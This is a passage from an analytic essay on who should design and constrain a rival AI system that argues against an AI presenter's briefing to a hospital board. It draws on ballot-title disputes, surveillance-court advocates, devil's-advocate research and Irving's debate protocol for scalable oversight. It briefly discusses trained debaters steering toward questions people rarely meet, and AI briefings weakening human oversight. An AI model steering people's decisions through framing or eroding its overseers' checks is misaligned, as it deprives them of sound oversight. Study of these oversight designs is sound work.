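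Bachrach and Baratz call a related practice nondecision-making. People limit a community's actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating its values, institutions and procedures. In their earlier article, they add that when this works best, nobody can connect it with a decision on any particular issue. (They reserve the word "power" for compliance under threat of a sanction, so framing would not count as power in their vocabulary.)

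Bachrach and Baratz's dispute with the political scientist Robert Dahl shows why this is hard to measure. Dahl had studied politics in New Haven, where a citizens' commission neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals, and he concluded that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it could just as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose. Likewise, a rival system that never changed a verdict might be useless, or the presenter might have stopped recommending anything it could attack. An auditor who compared verdicts with and without the rival framing would learn nothing about recommendations the presenter never made.

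Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of a nondecision does not separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. The objection matters for the missing ward trial because the designer may have excluded it on purpose, or two models with similar training may both have failed to generate it. The board loses the option either way, but holding the designer accountable would help directly only in the first case.

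A rival framing could even make a missing option harder to find. Schattschneider argued that the greatest danger to a political cause is usually a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws the public's attention away, rather than a direct attack. A vivid contest between "lives saved" and "lives lost" could similarly distract a board from the ward trial or the procedure's effect on waiting times. This is speculative, since a board torn between two bad descriptions might instead look for another option.

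### Who checks the designer

A hospital worried about the designer could appoint an auditor, or a third AI system, to check the settings. But someone would have to choose the auditor or design the third system, and that person might need checking too. This regress is a serious problem only if each new checker has about as much power as the one it checks.

The three sets of instructions show how steering power can shrink from one level to the next. Suppose an auditor may strike out one set before the designer chooses. If the designer wants approval, the auditor can hold approval to 55% by striking out the most favourable set or leave it at 62% by striking out another, so the auditor has 7 points of steering power. If the designer wants rejection, the auditor can make approval either 41% or 55%, which gives it 14 points. Both are less than the designer's original 21. If the auditor could choose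 the instructions instead, it would have all 21 points and would become the hospital's new designer.

An auditor that knew the designer's aims and the effect of each set of instructions could always strike out the designer's favourite set. Approval would then be 55% whichever verdict the designer preferred, so the designer would have no steering power over these settings. But the auditor might have to learn those aims and effects from tests that the designer ran.

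The regress may also be circular. Oberman finds that a fixed cap on how much a person follows an adviser limits one part of the harm, as long as the interaction itself can't raise the cap. But he points out that the people in an institution enforcing such a cap use AI systems themselves. If the auditors, ministers and voters who oversee the designer all rely on AI briefings, the systems they oversee could weaken their oversight.

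Many human institutions work tolerably well, although none has ever had an auditor who did not also need auditing. They usually rely on several bodies with different aims that can examine each other's work. Checks on a designer could work the same way, but only if the checkers have some source of information besides the systems under review.

### Four possible designers

The effect of all this depends on who the designer is. The table compares four candidates for the hospital's rival system.

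| Designer | Probable aim | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The presenter's own developer | Approval of the presenter's recommendations and customers' trust | Knows the presenter's weaknesses | Controls both descriptions |
| A competitor | Making the presenter look unreliable | Has a reason to search for faults | Exaggerates, and stays silent where both companies gain |
| A public body | Policy goals such as lower costs | Can publish its settings and answer to voters | Applies one tilt to many hospitals |
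| The affected people | Good care for themselves and their families | Have a reason to raise neglected options | Depend on experts and disagree among themselves |

The presenter's developer would probably build the most informed rival system, since the developer can see where the presenter tends to go wrong. But in the invented numbers the developer would keep 31 of its 40 points, and it would have little commercial reason to use its knowledge against its own product. It might still do so if customers could measure how well the rival system exposed omissions.

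A competitor would have the opposite incentive. If the presenter recommended adoption, the competitor would be tempted to choose the instructions that lower approval to 41%. The board could predict this bias and allow for it, but interests that the two companies share would be harder to correct for. For example, both sell AI briefings, so neither would be keen to tell the board that it could skip the briefing and visit the emergency ward instead.

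A public body has no product to sell, but that doesn't make it neutral. Schattschneider held that government is never fully neutral in political struggle. He observed that institutions treat some conflicts as legitimate and suppress others, much as the rules of football allow some kinds of violence and forbid the rest. A health ministry that pays for hospitals might prefer rival framings that stress cost. If it required the same system everywhere, even a small bias toward those framings would affect a great many patients. A public body's advantage is that courts, journalists and opposition parties already have ways to demand that it explain its decisions, though they would still need evidence of the bias.

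*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system rather than the people affected by the decision. A doctor or judge may judge well with AI support while the person subject to the decision has no chance to understand, question or change it. If patients helped design the rival system, they might insist that it cover waiting times, or ask why nobody had proposed a trial.

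But patients don't all want the same thing. Those with minor injuries might benefit from shorter waits, while those with serious conditions would be at greater risk if the new procedure failed. Most future emergency patients don't yet know they will need the hospital, so an organised patient group may speak for only some of them. Patients would also need technical help to turn their concerns into rewards and instructions, and whoever gave that help would gain some of the designer's steering power.

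## How the opponent could be chosen and constrained

None of the likely designers of a rival system is neutral, so a hospital would need rules that limit what the designer can do. A rule is worth having if it reduces the designer's discretion without giving that discretion to someone else. Governments, courts and the Catholic Church have all appointed official opponents, and their experience suggests which rules work.

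### Several designers, or one drawn by lot

A hospital could start by using several designers instead of one. In the invented numbers for the triage procedure, a single designer could move the chance of approval between 41% and 62% by choosing the instructions, and the standard instructions gave 55%. Suppose three designers each supply a rival framing, two of them use the standard instructions, and the chance of approval is the average of the three results. The third designer can then move it only between about 50% and 57%, a range of 7 points instead of 21.

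With three opponents, the board has to read four descriptions instead of two. If members treat each description as a vote, a sound recommendation loses three to one. Averaging also works only if the designers lean in different directions, as the weighted-average condition for competing advisers requires, and whoever picks the three can choose ones that lean the same way.

A lottery that draws one of the three designers for each decision requires less reading. The tilted designer still moves approval by only 7 points on average, but by the full 21 points for a board that draws it. Random assignment also lets the hospital compare the designers' systems, because any lasting difference in approval rates between designers must come from those systems. Detecting such a difference could take hundreds of decisions per designer.

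Someone still decides who is in the pool and whether a draw counts. If the pool contains one designer for each of the three sets of instructions, approval averages 52.7%. An official who wants approval and can quietly discard one unwelcome draw raises the average to 56.6%. A public record of every draw would prevent this. A harder problem would be explaining to patients why two hospitals with the same proposal got different opponents.

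### Publishing the instructions

If the designer has to publish the rival system's instructions before the system sees any decisions, the designer can't hide a rule such as stressing deaths whenever a proposal would replace a particular supplier's equipment. Outsiders could run the system themselves and test it for bias. They would also need the exact version of the model and the reward used in training, because Kenton and colleagues found that training for victory overrode an instruction to be fair. But the presenter's developer could also practice against the published system and learn which descriptions it answers badly.

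Publication does little to constrain a choice between accurate descriptions. California's attorney general, an elected party politician, writes the official title of each measure that citizens put on the ballot. Proposition 39, on the ballot for November 2026, would require identification from voters. KPBS's *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* (2026) reports that the title read "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements" while supporters collected signatures. In July the attorney general changed it to "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification." His office told CBS News, in *California attorney general criticized for changing wording of voter ID ballot measure*, that the titles or summaries of all nine citizen initiatives had changed that year, so a change alone is weak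 evidence of bias.

Supporters of the voter ID measure sued and lost. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge rejects challenge to California attorney general's description of voter ID measure* (2026), the judge found the attorney general's new wording accurate and held that the supporters were really objecting to the measure's provisions. On the same day, another judge tentatively found that the supporters had misled voters by claiming in the official guide that the measure would make voting easier. Judges can test a specific claim against a measure's text, but they have less to go on when both the chosen title and a milder alternative are accurate. In a 2017 dispute over a gas tax, an appeals court allowed the attorney general "considerable latitude", as KPBS notes.

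Critics want the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst to write the titles. Other states use nonpartisan officials or boards, or let a measure's supporters write its title. Any of these would change who writes the titles, and probably the bias, but the new writer would still have to choose among accurate titles.

### An opponent nominated by those who would lose

California has the two sides of a ballot measure write the arguments printed in its voter guide. Under the California Elections Code's *Arguments Concerning Measures Submitted To Voters* (2009), the supporters of a citizen initiative have priority in writing the argument for it, followed by associations of citizens and then individual voters. If nobody files an argument for one side, the Secretary of State invites the public to submit one. Each side then receives the other's argument and may write a rebuttal of up to 250 words,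 which the guide prints directly after the argument it answers. Both sides therefore have the same chance to read and answer the other's argument, whereas a rival system usually reads the presenter's text and gets the last word.

The order of priority doesn't settle which of several associations should write the case against a measure, so California's Secretary of State keeps some discretion. Officials may not check the arguments for accuracy or change them without a court order, according to the office's *About Ballot Arguments*. That prevents censorship by the state, but it leaves the other side, or anyone willing to sue, to challenge errors.

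A poll on Proposition 58 suggests how much such arguments achieve. The 2016 measure let schools bring back bilingual teaching, which Proposition 227 had largely ended in 1998. The attorney general's label began with "English Proficiency" and didn't mention Proposition 227. In *Strong Support for Prop. 58*, Citrin and DiCamillo (2016) randomly divided 1,426 likely voters into three groups and gave each a different description of the measure.

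| What voters read | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official label | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Description that mentioned the repeal | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| The same description plus one argument from each side | 39% | 41% | 20% |

Someone free to choose between the official label and the pollsters' description had a steering power of 39 points. Adding both arguments to the pollsters' description raised support by 9 points, less than a quarter as much. With both arguments added, opposition fell from 82% to 59% among Republicans but hardly changed among independents.

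Part of the 39 points came from respondents learning of the repeal, which the official label left out. The poll also didn't test that label together with the arguments. If the arguments had left support at 69%, the choice of description would still have made a difference of 30 points, but if they had reduced support to 50%, the difference would have been 11.

The measure won by 74% to 26%. Citrin, Levy and Wong conclude in *Politics and the English Language in California* that many supporters didn't know it would restore bilingual education, although the text of the law in the voter guide explicitly stated the repeal. The campaign for the measure raised $5.7 million and the campaign against it raised nothing. A right to nominate an opponent is little use to people who can't pay for one or get anyone to read what it writes.

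Voters also depend less on the official description when they hear about a measure elsewhere. In 2010, Fresno County failed to print court-ordered changes to the wording of two propositions, so its voters read different text from the rest of California. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, found that the wording affected the vote on a little-known measure about tax revenue but had no statistically significant effect on the vote on a hard-fought measure about global warming. If a hospital board will read nothing about the procedure except the two descriptions, it is in the same position as the voters deciding the tax measure.

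If a hospital copied this rule, the people who would lose from a decision would nominate the rival system's designer. They have good reason to look for faults and may know things that aren't on record. But somebody must decide who would lose, since patients with serious conditions are harmed if the new triage procedure fails, and the 30 additional patients who would survive under it are harmed if the board rejects it. Letting only those harmed by change nominate the designer would favour the old procedure, which may already have an advantage. The Journalist's Resource summarises survey experiments by Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz (2021), who found it easier to move voters towards "no" than towards "yes".

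### Opponents appointed by the people who decide

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on government requests for surveillance, and until 2015 it usually heard only the government. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the presiding judges of the court and its appeals court to name at least five outside advocates. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate. The advocates need security clearances. The 2015 law let them read the legal material and applications that the court considered relevant, but gave them no right to appeal.

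The court has ruled both for and against the advocates it appointed. In 2015 it approved the FBI's rules for searching data from foreign surveillance, although its advocate had argued that the safeguards were too weak. In 2018 it agreed with its advocates that revised rules were deficient. The appeals court upheld part of that ruling in 2019, and the government changed the rules. Nobody can know what the judges would have decided without the advocates.

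Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decide when to appoint an outside advocate, and they mostly do so for questions of law. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four applications without an outside advocate. If the hospital board could decide when to call in a rival system, it would probably do so for decisions it already found difficult, and not for those that look easy, where the presenter's omissions do the most harm.

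For about four centuries, the Catholic Church had a permanent official, appointed by the pope, who had to raise objections when it considered declaring someone a saint. His title was promoter of the faith, but people came to know him as the devil's advocate. He could read the witnesses' testimony and the candidate's own writings, and the candidate's lawyer had to answer his objections. In 1983 John Paul II replaced this contest with a historical investigation under an official called the relator. The promoter of the faith now chairs the meeting of theologians who assess the case.

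The rise in canonisations under John Paul II is weak evidence of the effect of losing the devil's advocate, though people often cite it. He canonised 482 people, compared with 98 under all earlier popes of the twentieth century. But about 340 of the 482 belonged to three groups of martyrs from Korea, Vietnam and China, and earlier popes had already beatified nearly all of them, which is the step before sainthood. The Church also reduced the number of miracles it required, and the pope wanted saints from more countries. Even a clean comparison would show only that fewer objections led to more approvals, not whether the additional approvals were mistakes.

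### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

Experiments on assigned dissent avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare groups that differ only in whether they had an opponent. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments favoured devil's advocacy over a single expert's recommendation but was less clear about full counterplans (dialectical inquiry). De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as showing that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't.

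Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe earlier research as showing that both methods improve group performance compared with an expert-based approach. But Schweiger and Finger (1984) had questioned how researchers implemented them. Many of the studies used a laboratory task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues. Schweiger and Finger found signs that the order of presentation affected the results, which could make one method look better for reasons unrelated to its content.

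Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters that a dissenter means what they say. Nemeth describes one of the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant seemed to be discussing with other people how much compensation someone should receive, but the researchers had written all the other contributions in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that it should be low. In some groups, another person argued for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both cases.

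When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly produced thoughts that supported their original position, while those who had faced sincere dissent considered more sides of the question. In a later experiment, Nemeth's group told some participants what the devil's advocate really believed, and measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent did better than every version of the assigned role. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with somebody who is pretending.

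Varol (2018) goes too far in concluding from this kind of research that appointing a devil's advocate doesn't work. Schwenk compared assigned critics with an expert's recommendation, and Nemeth compared them with sincere dissenters, so assigned dissent could easily be better than no dissent and worse than sincere dissent. Nemeth's first experiment also measured how people thought, not whether they set the right compensation.

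A rival system that must always oppose is a devil's advocate, so these results are a reason to expect less from it than from a system that is free to agree. But it isn't clear that they carry over to AI systems. Human dissenters are persuasive partly because standing alone against a group is risky and so signals conviction, while an AI system risks nothing by disagreeing. People might treat every AI objection as a role, or they might not care whether it is one. The experiments with AI advocates don't settle this, since researchers assigned the positions in most of them.

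Because Nemeth kept the arguments identical, the difference must have come from what people believed about the speaker. A designer could therefore change a verdict by writing "an independent system disagrees" instead of "we told this system to object", without altering the rival framing. A rule that specifies the rival system's instructions should also specify how the hospital introduces it.

### Order, missing options and routine tests

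Half the board could see the two descriptions in one order and half in the other. This is easy to do, and it means the designer no longer chooses which description comes first. But it doesn't correct for differences in length or in when the documents arrive, or for the tendency of negative wording to dominate in either order. With nine members, the halves can't be equal, so a coin toss could decide which order five of them see.

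Letting the opponent add missing options addresses a problem that opposed descriptions can leave unsolved. Voters on Proposition 58 could only choose yes or no. When Citrin and colleagues offered three options in June 2016, 43% preferred to let pupils learn in their native language for up to a year, 36% wanted only English, and 16% wanted classes in the native language to remain available throughout school. In October the figures were 34%, 39% and 22%. A yes vote allowed schools to adopt any of these, including the least popular one, and no argument in the voter guide could add a separate vote on the one-year option.

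For the hospital, the right to add options should extend beyond the two AI systems, because a nurse or a patient might think of the ward trial when neither system does. Somebody must check that each new option is feasible, which takes time, and a determined opponent could propose more alternatives than the board can review. A deadline and a limit on the number of additions would help, but whoever sets the limit decides which options remain. The board would also have to fix its voting procedure before it knows the options, because with three or more, the order of the votes can decide the winner.

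An auditor could routinely test the designer's influence directly by keeping the record and the presenter's description fixed, varying the rival system's instructions, and measuring how much the verdicts change. This would catch biases that someone reading the instructions would miss. The test needs hundreds of readers for each version of the instructions, and they should resemble hospital board members, who are expensive to recruit.

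The auditor must also choose which decisions to test. Suppose different instructions move verdicts by 2 points when the record can settle the matter and by 21 points when the decision depends on values. The average movement would be about 6 points if 80% of the test decisions were factual, and about 17 points if 80% were about values. With a limit of 10 points, the same rival system would pass the first test and fail the second.

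### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

The choice of test questions matters just as much in a more formal proposal. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people answer some questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, as they may when a question's wording misleads them.

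In his version of debate, one AI system, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Their argument leads to smaller questions, which people answer. Bob has an extra power. He chooses a rule *R* that marks every possible question *x* with 1 or 0, and whenever the debate reaches a question marked 1, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. The rule must satisfy

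Pr[*R*(*x*) = 1] ≤ *ε*,

where the probability is for a question drawn from some distribution *μ*. With *ε* at 0.01, Bob may overrule 1% of answers, counted by how often each question comes up under *μ*.

If both systems have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that holds no matter which *ε*-fraction of the answers is wrong. If people are wrong on at most that share, Bob could have targeted exactly the answers they got wrong, so a winning argument doesn't depend on those answers.

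A rule covering every possible question is far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking it about each question separately, to decide whether to reject the human answer. Sampling questions from *μ* would show whether the copy rejects too many answers. But the copy would have to think through a great deal before the debate began, which Irving says could be very hard. He is also less sure what the rule guarantees when the debaters' abilities are limited.

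The guarantee depends on both *ε* and *μ*. If Alice has 12 separate reasons to adopt the triage procedure, each sufficient by itself and each resting on one human answer, Bob must overrule all 12. If *μ* describes the questions people ordinarily get, each of the 12 might come up once in 1,000 questions, for a total of 1.2%. If *μ* describes the questions that arise in these debates, each might come up once in 100, for a total of 12%.

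| Share Bob may overrule | Measured on ordinary questions | Measured on questions from debates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Argument survives | Argument survives |
| 2% | Argument fails | Argument survives |
| 15% | Argument fails | Argument fails |

Irving points out that the distribution of questions in debates can be very different from that of ordinary questions, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet. Designers can observe the debate distribution by running the trained systems, but they may not know the ordinary one. However, if people make more mistakes on strange questions, it is harder to believe that they err on at most *ε* of the questions in debates. Measuring errors on ordinary questions makes the assumption easier to accept, but Bob might then be able to overrule nearly everything that matters in a specialised debate.

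In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that nobody can check *ε* by experiment when there is no true answer to compare people's answers with. He also offered a pessimistic analogy in which an oracle takes the place of the people. The oracle always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The oracle's answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them. Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. The hospital's 12 answers are also a tiny fraction when *μ* covers ordinary questions of every kind, so Bob could overrule all of them too.

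Irving replied to the question about *ε* but not to the analogy. He wrote that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which would give some idea of how often the usual answers are wrong. This requires knowing *μ*, which he conceded is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing" but expected to need it for a number of safety settings.

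More experts could improve the hospital's estimate of a 5% chance of failure, but they couldn't show that a board is mistaken about how much risk to accept. A partial substitute for an answer key would be to ask the same questions in two logically equivalent wordings and count how often the majority answer changes. It changes in the disease problem, so at least one of the two majorities must be wrong if wording should make no difference. The count would give only a lower bound on *ε*, because people can also be wrong in the same way under both wordings. Somebody would also have to choose the questions and the rewordings.

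Irving's other answer gives the designer even more discretion. A company that sells the system decides what counts as progress and loses customers if Bob blocks too many proposals, so it would have a commercial reason to conclude that progress stops at 1% and not at 2%. In the example, that conclusion would be enough for the argument for the procedure to hold.

The designer also chooses which statement Alice must defend. If she must show that the new procedure is better and fails, the hospital keeps the old one, but if she must show that the old procedure is better and fails, the hospital may adopt the new one. The choice of statement decides the outcome when Bob can defeat either argument with the errors he is allowed to introduce.
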